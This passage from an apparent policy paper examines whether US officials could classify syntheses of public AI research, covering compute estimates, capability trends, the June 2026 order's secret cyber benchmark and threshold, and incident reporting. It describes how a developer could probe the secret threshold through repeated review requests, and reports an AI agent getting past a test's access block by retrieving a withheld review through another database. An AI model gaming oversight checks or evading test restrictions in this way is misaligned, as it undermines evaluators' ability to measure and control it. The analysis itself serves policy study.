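The damage is harder to describe. A foreign competitor would learn roughly how much compute an American company had needed to reach a given level of ability, but it probably knows that already. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who favour more openness and so might be inclined to play down its harms, argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that most or all leading developers in the United States and China understand the industry's general technical metrics. Their argument is plausible because Chinese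 developers train large models themselves and can measure their own runs.

An official has a better case for classifying a compilation of data centre locations. A database that lists sites with their owners, power supply and likely use could help someone choose targets for sabotage, much as Gorman's map of fibre-optic cables could have. The permits and satellite images behind such a list are public, though, so an agency would have to explain what its own list adds. It might add a lot if officials know which sites run government work.

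A comment on a compute estimate could also be classified if it draws on official knowledge. Suppose an analyst compares Epoch AI's estimate with a confidential figure the company gave an agency, and writes that the estimate is 30% too low. An original classifier could classify that remark if disclosing it would damage national security, for the same reason the CIA kept secret its verdict on the Yale physicist's count of atomic bombs. Epoch AI's own estimate would stay outside the order, even if it were exactly right.

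### Trends and forecasts

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability by time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If a model succeeds on 90% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take two hours and 20% of those that take eight hours, its time horizon is two hours. METR then plots the horizons of successive models and estimates how quickly they double.

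The doubling time is a relationship that no single score reveals, but METR publishes it along with the scores, so an agency that repeated the calculation would find nothing new. Fist and colleagues give doubling times of seven months for software development and five months for cybersecurity. Anyone can calculate from these two numbers that, if the rates held for 35 months, the software measure would double five times and grow 32-fold, and the cybersecurity measure would double seven times and grow 128-fold.

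A calculation based on public research could be classified if an official adds a secret to it. Suppose the government would take special precautions once models reached a classified level of cyber ability, and that level is eight times what today's best model can do. If ability doubles every five months, models would reach that level after three doublings, or 15 months. An agency could classify that date, because a reader could combine it with the public trend to work out the secret level. The trend itself would remain unclassified.

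Roadmaps raise the same issue. A private author might combine trends in chips, electricity and algorithms to predict that power will limit American developers in a certain year. The prediction could help a rival plan its spending, but the rival would have to decide whether the author was right. An official roadmap from the same sources does more damage because it shows where the government expects to be weak and what it means to fund. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance treats an official evaluation as a reason for classifying a compilation, and a government forecast is the clearest AI example of such an evaluation.

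### Surveys of training methods

A survey of published training methods might help a competitor more than a trend line would, because it can save experiments. Suppose researchers have published 20 ways of improving a model, and some interfere with others. If testing one pair costs $100,000 (an invented figure), testing all 190 possible pairs costs $19 million. A survey that identifies the compatible pairs lets the reader skip most of those tests, while one that only describes the 20 methods does not.

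Only the more informative survey reveals a new relationship, and writing it is closer to research than to compiling. If a government laboratory wrote it, section 1.7(e) would be almost unnecessary, because the list of compatible pairs would be new information that the laboratory produced. An original classifier could consider classifying the list under the ordinary conditions. Quist reached the same view of expert compilations.

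The damage such a survey could do depends on how recent the methods it covers are. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's ability to its compute, data and architecture, in 2022. Companies now disclose much less. Fist and colleagues want them to resume publishing such details, but accept that some recent breakthroughs, particularly ones that foreign companies have not matched, may be less suited to publication.

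An ordinary literature survey can't draw on an unpublished breakthrough, so their exception concerns company secrets more than syntheses. The exception would matter if an employee of an AI company wrote the survey, because her choice of methods might show which ones her employer uses. But any objection would have to come from the employer, under her contract or trade secret law. The government has no claim to the information unless the company did the work for an agency.

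### Which model is the most dangerous

Officials have the strongest argument that a synthesis could damage national security when it compares models' cyber and biological abilities. If a table showed that a model anyone can download finds software flaws almost as well as one its developer restricts, an attacker would know which to use. A table of how much each model helps an untrained person through the steps of growing a pathogen would be worse, because it might reveal the step where a particular model makes the difference between failure and success. Defenders and lawmakers can use the same tables to decide which models need safeguards.

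The government had been publishing comparisons of this kind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing unit in the Commerce Department, evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and for finding security flaws in DeepSeek's. But officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented a new order on AI security, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Budd wrote to Cairncross on 26 June, asking him to let the centre publish its research where possible.

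An instruction to stop publishing CAISI's assessments does not classify them. They are government records, so someone could request one under FOIA, and the Department would need an exemption to withhold it. The Department could classify an assessment that met the order's conditions, or it could rely on the exemption for companies' confidential business information. Either approach looks unlikely to work for reports that CAISI has already published.

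Private authors can still compare models using other public sources. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic list vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute in the documents they publish with new models. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. These results come from different tests, so a ranking based on them would be rough. An official who tried to block such a ranking would also be trying to suppress the companies' own announcements.

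Comparisons between models can also be evidence against the government's own decisions. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer to comply. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders objected in a letter that Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their argument depended on comparing models, so if only officials could see the comparisons, nobody outside the government could check whether the restriction made sense.

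The same report gives an example of a link that an official could classify. Intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test Mythos on highly sensitive government computer systems, and an unnamed official said that the model identified vulnerabilities within hours. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official cautioned that finding a flaw quickly does not mean exploiting it as quickly. The names of the systems and their flaws would easily pass all four questions, since the government controls the systems, the damage is obvious and the details are not public. A private author who repeats Warner's remark reveals neither the names nor the flaws.

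### The June 2026 order

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They were also to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, and the agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

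The designation matters because of a voluntary framework in the same section. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

Trump clearly meant the benchmarking process to be secret, but the threshold's status is less clear because he did not separately call it classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats the threshold as classified and points out that the order contains no public definition of a covered model. It also objects that the NSA's Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error.

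Section 3 also contains a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, so it doesn't stop officials from using other powers. The restriction on Anthropic's models came ten days after Trump signed the order, and De Mooy describes it as an export control order that shut the models down for nineteen days. The disclaimer also covers only models, so an author can't rely on it to protect a synthesis such as a paper or database about a model. She doesn't need to, because nothing else in section 3 gives officials power over her work.

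The administration has kept the framework secret as well as the benchmark. On 4 August officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but said they would not release it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In a September letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump to publish it. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for the text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

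On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that the government gave Protect Democracy. One entry is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, the last of which covers internal deliberations, and claimed that it could not separate out any harmless part.

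The government doesn't need a mosaic argument for a document that its own officials wrote. The question under Exemption 1 is whether they properly classified it. Protect Democracy could ask how seven pages on a voluntary arrangement can contain no sentence that is safe to release, since Trump had already published the 30-day limit and the basic procedure. The August review meeting might also help Protect Democracy. If officials gave the text to company staff without security clearances, the government would have difficulty arguing that disclosure would damage national security, but the meeting doesn't prove that they did.

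### Working back to a secret threshold

An outsider might be able to estimate the NSA's threshold from public test scores. Suppose one model scores 63 on a public test of cyber ability and another scores 71. If it becomes known that only the second is covered, the threshold probably lies between those scores on the public test's scale. Learning whether a later model that scores 67 is covered would halve that range.

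A developer could search more deliberately, because the framework allows it to ask about models still under development. It could submit a version that scores 67, then one that scores 65 or 69 depending on the answer, then one in the middle of the remaining gap. Three answers would narrow the gap from eight points to one. The NSA could prevent this by refusing repeated requests or testing only models that a developer intends to release.

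Public reporting gives some clues about where the line is. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to the most advanced products of American developers and exempt cheaper software. R&D World inferred in June that cheap open-weight models were below the line for the time being. Neither report gives a number, and Politico's suggests that officials may consider a model's developer and product type as well as its scores.

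The estimate could also be wrong because the public and classified tests measure different things. Suppose a model's classified score can differ from its public score by up to ten points in either direction. The uncovered model with a public score of 63 might then have a classified score as low as 53, and the covered one with a public score of 71 might have a classified score as high as 81. An outsider would know only that the threshold lies between 53 and 81, a range too wide to be of much use.

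Outsiders also need to know which models the NSA has designated. The framework is voluntary, so a model may go unreviewed only because its developer declined to take part. The NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A developer might reveal a designation itself, for instance by announcing that it had delayed a release for review.

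#### What disclosure of the threshold would harm

Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but gives a reason for keeping the benchmark secret. An adversary who had it could work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. That is a good argument for classifying the test questions and detailed results, but not the threshold, since somebody who learns that the threshold corresponds to 67 on a public test still knows nothing about the exploits in the classified benchmark.

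Officials could argue instead that a developer who knew the threshold would tune a model to score just below it. De Mooy answers that export control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could design their products to fall just under those limits too, but officials still thought it more useful for companies to know their obligations. She also admits that any published number is only a screen, because developers can stay below a compute threshold and then improve a model with little additional compute after its main training.

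The damage from revealing the threshold seems modest, but an official could probably describe enough of it to satisfy a deferential court. The argument that disclosure would cause damage would be stronger if the agencies used the same threshold to decide when to defend against a foreign model, because an adversary could then tell which of its models would escape attention.

#### Who could classify what

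The government produced the threshold, the test questions and any list of covered models, so an original classifier can consider classifying each. The NSA might also refuse a FOIA request for the decision on a single model by arguing that several such decisions, combined with public scores, would reveal the threshold. This would be a much more specific mosaic claim than most that courts have accepted, because a judge could see each step of the inference. The NSA would still have to show that public scores track its own scores closely enough for the inference to work.

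Publishing totals without names might still reveal the threshold. De Mooy recommends yearly unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what outcome. Suppose the government announces that it reviewed twelve models and found five covered, and outsiders can work out which twelve from the companies' announcements. If the NSA's test ranks the models in the same order as the public one, the threshold lies between the fifth and sixth highest scores. The NSA could still publish statistics without revealing this if it gave only a range or waited until it had changed the threshold.

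An outsider who estimates the threshold from public scores alone, without access to the decisions, does not produce government information, even if her estimate is right. If the threshold is classified, an NSA employee who told her she was right would be disclosing classified information. Employees of a participating developer may learn an official decision under a nondisclosure agreement or with a security clearance. They can't avoid the resulting duties of secrecy by citing public scores that point to the same conclusion.

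### When the government runs or pays for the project

The first question is no obstacle if the government runs an AI project itself. The project's staff lists, titles, budgets and results would be official records, and an official could classify a compilation of them under section 1.7(e) if it revealed something new. The closest precedent is the *Technical Abstract Bulletin*, whose unclassified entries the Defense Department withheld because together they might show the direction of military research.

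Combining public figures on chip use could reveal a secret project. Suppose a government computing centre has announced that it has 100,000 chips, and an unclassified report lists allocations for its twelve projects that add up to 60,000. A reader can conclude that the other 40,000 chips are idle, under repair or working on something that the report left out. If the centre's director has also boasted that no chip stands idle for long, the reader can be fairly sure that there is a large unlisted project, even though no single item reveals it.

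An official could protect the project by withholding the total or some of the allocations, as Quist's keystone principle requires. If the total is already public, the official would have to withhold allocations or give them as broad ranges. Classifying only the report while releasing each of the twelve allocations on request would not protect the project, because anyone could add them up.

Staff lists can also reveal secret work. If 30 specialists in one subject disappear from an official directory in the same month, a reader may guess that they have joined a secret project. An outsider who compiled names from conference programmes and professional profiles could notice the same pattern without breaking the classification rules. The one exception is a 1982 law under which a person without access to secrets can commit a crime by engaging in a pattern of activities meant to expose covert intelligence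 agents, but few AI researchers would be covert agents.

Negative results are a harder case, because each failed method might be too minor to classify alone. To classify a full list of the failures, an official would still have to identify a relationship that the list reveals, and showing that it would save a competitor time would not be enough.

The clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June is a current example of an official compilation. He told the agencies to form it in voluntary collaboration with companies, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. One record might describe a flaw in a product that hospitals use, and another might show which hospitals have not installed the repair. Together they would form a list of hospitals open to attack, and an official could easily describe the damage from its release. A private security researcher who built such a list from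 public scans could do the same harm, but the order would not apply to her.

#### Grants, contracts and testing centres

In the same order, Trump asked the budget office to identify grants that could fund research on using AI to detect vulnerabilities. If an agency made such a grant to a university without classifying the work, Reagan's 1985 directive would give the agency no basis for later blocking publication of a survey of detection methods.

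Contractors have less freedom. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres the Defense Department already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's evaluation standards for AI models. Their reports would be produced for the government, so they could be classified. An outside assessor could improve the NSA's decisions, as the proposal intends, without making them more public.

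CAISI is the closest thing to a government AI project, though it tests models and doesn't build them. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test new models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported a week later that the announcement was gone. According to the Wall Street Journal, White House officials had told CAISI to remove it. The list of companies reveals little by itself, but combined with the dates of their model releases it might help someone work out which models the government had tested and how long the testing took. The deletion doesn't make the list secret, because the Department had already released it officially and news organisations had reported it.

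By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had stopped publishing research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). This might affect FOIA requests. FOIA covers the Commerce Department, but courts treat the President's closest advisers as outside it, so a report held only in those advisers' files would be harder to get than one CAISSI keeps, even if nobody classified it.

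### What the Super Intelligence Force has said

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* names the task force's leaders as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The Wall Street Journal described its charter as covering AI risks, how the government now learns about breaches and other incidents, and improvements agencies could make with their existing powers, but research secrecy is not among those tasks.

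The leaders' reported remarks have been mostly about incidents at AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes their warning that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. In an interview on 17 October, reported by MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said he wanted a candid exchange that would keep officials informed without slowing developers down. He was discussing what companies tell the government, so although the remark sounds unfavourable to broad secrecy for research, it does not establish a policy on what researchers may publish.

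The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Stan, this started the 120-day period, which would end on 12 February 2027, but MeriTalk's account implies that it began with Trump's announcement and would end on 1 February. At their first meeting, the members agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of AI models. Much of the report will presumably come from open research. Because the White House is commissioning it, an official could classify all or part of it if it met the other conditions, unlike a private review of the same papers.

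Incident reports could have a larger effect. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the task force, is to build a system through which companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Each report might describe a minor failure, but a government database of hundreds could show which safeguards fail most often across the industry and which methods defeat several companies' models at once. Section 1.7(e) covers this kind of additional relationship, and an official could easily describe how an attacker would use it.

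The companies would keep their own reports, and the government could not classify a failure just because a company had reported it. But once companies had an official place to send reports, they might stop describing failures publicly, and outside researchers would lose that information. Requiring companies to publish a summary of each report they file would reduce that risk, and Clayton has said that the task force is considering mandatory reporting.

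The Justice Department set up a parallel task force under a memorandum of 13 October. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists six jobs for it, including coordinating investigations, recommending enforcement priorities and advising on legislation. None specifically concerns classification or publication, though prosecutors who want to stop foreign misuse of American AI might take an interest in cases about technical data. In early December AI companies met officials to discuss the voluntary accord that several of them had signed in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and wanted an independent committee to first meet by 31 January 2027.

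## Whether classifying a synthesis would keep it secret

An agency can classify its own survey of open AI research, but a foreign laboratory can read the same papers and write a similar survey. Classification therefore delays a rival only for as long as the rival needs to redo the work.

### How long a rival needs

The rebuilding time is roughly

time = effort ÷ (number of people × speed-up from tools).

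Suppose a synthesis takes 15 person-years, the Manhattan Project's guideline for substantial effort. Five people working by hand would need three years to rebuild it. If AI tools cut the effort thirtyfold, they would need a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The factor of thirty is an assumption, and the answer changes a lot if it applies to only part of the work. Suppose the tools speed up nine-tenths of it, and the team must do the rest by hand, such as deciding between conflicting results:

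| Assumed speed-up | Total effort | Time for five people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 person-years | 3 years |
| Thirtyfold on nine-tenths of the work | 1.95 person-years | About 20 weeks |
| Thirtyfold on all of it | 0.5 person-years | About 5 weeks |

Even with infinitely fast tools, the manual tenth would take these five people nearly 16 weeks.

Quist assumed in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that a rival would spend about as much effort on a compilation as the original compiler had. That was reasonable in 1991, but a rival with today's tools may need far less effort than a government team spent a few years ago. An official who uses the original effort to judge how well classification would protect a synthesis will overestimate the protection, and the error will grow as the tools improve.

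A short delay can still be useful if it gives officials time to fix a problem. If an agency learns from combined records that fifty hospitals share an unrepaired software flaw, five weeks may be enough to repair it before an attacker compiles the same list. Officials have no similar repair to make while a survey of training methods is kept secret, so the delay is useful only if the survey goes out of date quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months in language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, someone using methods three years old needs about 23 times as much compute as someone using current ones, while someone five weeks behind needs only about 11% more. Keeping the survey secret for three years would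 therefore set a rival back a great deal, but keeping it secret for five weeks would make very little difference.

### What tests of AI agents show

The most dramatic claim about speed concerns Otto-SR, an AI system for systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the studies on a question under fixed rules. According to *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025), researchers using it claimed to have reproduced and updated an issue of the Cochrane reviews, a respected series on medical evidence, in two days. At one year per review, the same work would have taken 12 work-years, which, taken literally, implies a speed-up of more than a thousandfold. But the reviews already existed, so somebody had framed the questions and settled what counted as evidence. The year per review is also a rule of thumb rather than a measurement of the labour.

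Tests of accuracy are less encouraging. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared five AI models with experts who had reviewed research on dangerous pathogens, using 16,248 articles. It scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system makes few false claims and misses little. The best model scored 0.87 at choosing relevant articles from their full text. None averaged above 0.67 at extracting the data, partly because studies report the same quantity separately by age group, place or severity, and a model must match each number to its context. The researchers concluded that the models were not reliable enough to work unsupervised.

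Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested the whole task. They turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions, let AI agents search the web for answers, and compared the agents' conclusions with the reviewers' own. They blocked access to the reviews and anything published after them. The best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored an F1 of 0.337, which is about what an agent would get if the review supported 30% of its statements and those statements covered 40% of the reviewers' points. The scoring is strict, since a true statement that the review doesn't support still counts against the agent.

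When the researchers removed the block, the systems scored between 0.020 and 0.172 higher. This comes close to testing a mosaic claim, because it compares systems that have the synthesis with systems that have only its sources. The finished review helped, but usually not by much, and some of the gain may have come from later papers that the block had also excluded. The block was also hard to maintain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fetched one review's text from another database using an identifier it remembered, until the researchers closed that route.

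These results support a large speed-up in finding and sorting papers but a much smaller one in judging what the papers show together, which makes the table's middle row more plausible than its last. They also understate what a rival could do, because a foreign laboratory would have experts to correct the agents' mistakes and developers have released stronger models since these tests.

### Joining two literatures

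Combining published work can also produce knowledge that none of the authors had. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, compared the titles of articles on fish oil with those on Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood flow to the fingers and toes drops sharply, usually in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a research tool based on his approach, a few reports mentioned that Raynaud's patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. Other articles, which never mentioned Raynaud's, reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help the patients, a connection that the paper calls therapeutically useful.

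According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge", published facts that remain unconnected because specialists in one field don't read the other's work. He later looked for similar links between magnesium and migraine, and in research on viruses as weapons. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* traces a field of research back to his discoveries.

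Swanson's link is the sort of additional relationship that section 1.7(e) of Obama's order requires, so an agency that found a comparable link in weapons research could have classified its own report on the link. But hiding the link by withholding one of the articles would have been much harder, because an official who read the fish-oil papers in 1985 had no reason to think of Raynaud's syndrome. The keystone principle would not have helped, because officials could not have identified the key piece before someone made the discovery.

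Much of the value of a synthesis like Swanson's comes from the difficulty of choosing which subjects to compare. A thousand specialties make 499,500 pairs, too many for anyone to read through. If software can check every pair for shared terms and give experts a short list, a rival no longer needs Swanson's insight, although it still has to weed out the coincidences.

### Facts scattered across training data

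AI models may also combine facts without being asked to. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied whether developers can keep a model ignorant of something dangerous by deleting explicit statements of it from the training data. In one experiment they gave five cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on 25,225 statements about where these places lay in relation to known cities more than 2,000 kilometres away, with some error added to the distances. When asked what country City 50337 was in, or what people ate there, the model beat the baseline, though no single statement had identified Paris.

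GPT-3.5's ability was unreliable, and it failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in another task. The larger GPT-4 did better. GPT-3.5 picked up the answer to the city task during training, but it essentially failed the task when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and did not let it reason step by step.

The experiment also shows how much an official might have to withhold. One exact distance from a known city puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle. A second usually leaves two possible points, and a third eliminates one of them. To hide Paris, an official holding about 5,000 exact distances would have to suppress all but two, and even two might reveal the city because few large cities lie near either point. In the earlier submarine example, withholding one of two bits was enough. Published research is often closer to the Paris example, because many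 papers support the same conclusion.

Later experiments have found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about examples they see later. It also reports evidence that models learn more from sources that have proved reliable. Weighing sources by reliability is part of a human reviewer's work. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to make choices that fit a pattern, such as always taking the risky option, could sometimes describe the pattern themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) notes that training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it behave more broadly as if it lived in the 19th century.

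These are laboratory results. In the city experiment, Treutlein and colleagues gave the model thousands of statements in a few formats, all pointing to the same small set of answers. Clues to a government secret would be far fewer, take many different forms, and be scattered among unrelated documents. The research gives officials a reason to check what a model can infer, but it doesn't show that any model has worked out a secret this way.

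### Two conclusions from cheaper aggregation

Because aggregation has become easier, some people conclude that governments should protect single items more strictly. A shipping record that was harmless when an analyst needed a year to collect the others may be dangerous once software can collect them overnight. In 1991 hardly anyone matched the expert reader Quist told classifiers to assume. A rival with AI tools comes much closer to knowing everything available, even if it still needs human experts to judge the information.

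Others conclude that classifying a synthesis of open research is futile, because anyone can combine the same sources. Quist agreed, for two practical reasons. Protecting information costs money, which is wasted if an adversary can get the same information fairly easily without spying. Employees and the public also lose respect for classification markings when they see them on information that obviously can't be kept secret.

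An official can accept both conclusions, which follow from the same fact. Stricter protection works for items that the government hasn't released, such as a year of its own shipping records. It can't withdraw a published paper, and if officials extend it to every item that might someday combine with another, it covers nearly everything, as the *Bassiouni* ruling on the CIA's public sources showed. The argument that classifying a synthesis is futile applies fully only when the parts are public and the official has added nothing to them. Software can't recover the government's own evaluation from published claims. Officials would do best to decide whether to protect their own items before release, considering how software could combine them, and to classify a synthesis only for what it adds.

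### What silence gives away

Readers can learn something from the fact that a synthesis has been withheld. American physicists agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, later looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission and noticed that papers on the subject had stopped appearing. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so his letter was not the only reason the programme went ahead.

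Flyorov's inference was strong because many researchers in an active field had stopped publishing at the same time. A single author who stops publishing may have changed jobs or lost her funding. Flyorov learned from the silence that a bomb was worth pursuing, but not how to make one.

If officials persuaded a private institute to stop updating a well-known database of AI training runs, its regular users would notice, and a foreign service could look at the latest entries for the reason. An agency that classifies a survey it has never mentioned avoids this problem, because nobody is expecting the survey. A leaked title might give away more, since a rival who learned that an agency had classified a survey of two particular subjects would know which of the 499,500 pairs of subjects to examine.

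### RAND's levels of protection

The alternative to guarding a synthesis is to guard the unpublished results that others would need to match it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how AI companies could do this for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They don't count public general knowledge as an algorithmic insight unless a company has built it into its own private implementation. Companies don't need classification authority to guard these insights, because the know-how is theirs.

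Each of the five proposed security levels is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the level below. The weakest attacker is roughly one person with $1,000 and a few days, and the strongest is a state that puts 1,000 people and up to $1 billion into a single operation over several years. Much of the protection comes from compartmentalisation, or dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At the second level, companies informally share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal compartments and monitoring for disloyal employees, and the fourth separates the compartments by encryption. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and companies may need to house staff on site and restrict their travel.

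They also consider an insight's "shelf life", which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon somebody else discovers it. This again compares rebuilding time with usefulness. Companies can make the comparison better than an official judging a finished survey, because they know which of their methods are unpublished and which of their experiments failed. The experts RAND consulted regarded knowledge of what doesn't work as an important part of an insight, and a survey of published successes would largely miss it.

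One weakness of the plan is that the most valuable ideas are often the easiest to steal, because someone can explain them in a short conversation. The experts worried most about people, including staff who talk too freely at conferences. Strict compartments would also stop researchers from combining ideas across teams, as Swanson did across literatures, so a company could miss new discoveries while protecting the ones it has. The framework is based on the judgment of 20 experts and a review of past cases, and nobody has tested it by trying to steal something from a company that follows it. RAND leaves each company to decide which insights are worth protecting this way.

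Still, classification at the lower levels imposes little burden and protects something that isn't public yet. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency administers classified AI benchmarks under the June 2026 order. The same reasoning supports classifying those benchmarks, because a rival can't rebuild unpublished test questions from journals.

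### Research published abroad

An American classification order has no effect on researchers in other countries, so its value depends partly on how much they publish. Fox (2020), in *An Entwined AI Future*, a report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, contrasted AI with stealth aircraft. The United States kept its monopoly on stealth for nearly two decades although thousands of people worked on it, whereas AI results came mostly from companies and circulated freely across borders. Fox therefore thought the government should control particular military applications and data sets, along with some advanced chips, but not the fundamentals of AI.

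Leading American companies now publish less, so openness is a weaker argument against secrecy for the most recent work than it was in 2020. But Fox also described the important innovations as coming mainly from laboratories in the United States, which has become less true. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite China's DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks while apparently using about a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek published technical reports on both models, but its figure of $5.6 million for V3's final training run left out the earlier research and experiments, so readers still had less to work with than DeepSeek's own staff.

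A rival can also use open models to do the aggregation. Four of the five models in the pathogen study were open, and three of those came from Chinese companies. Two of the open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, were the best at choosing relevant articles. The researchers also tried to test two of Anthropic's Claude models, but they refused the work. An American company can keep its own service from helping someone assemble sensitive material, but this doesn't stop anybody who has downloaded a capable model.

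Counting papers cannot show what share of frontier work is public, because the amount of unpublished work is unknown. The examples suggest that a synthesis of methods a year or two old would reveal little to a well-funded foreign laboratory.

Classifying an independent synthesis hurts the public and legislators more than it hurts a rival. A foreign intelligence service can assign five people to rebuild it, but a congressional aide with a vote next week or a reporter checking a company's claims usually can't. They would have to rely on summaries from the agencies and companies whose decisions they are supposed to examine. When a bill sets a threshold for training compute, for example, legislators need someone outside the industry to estimate which models it would cover. Outside researchers can also correct mistakes in a published estimate, such as a wrong guess about the length of a training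 run, but they can't correct a classified one. These losses begin at once and continue after a rival has rebuilt the synthesis, since the rival has no reason to publish its version.
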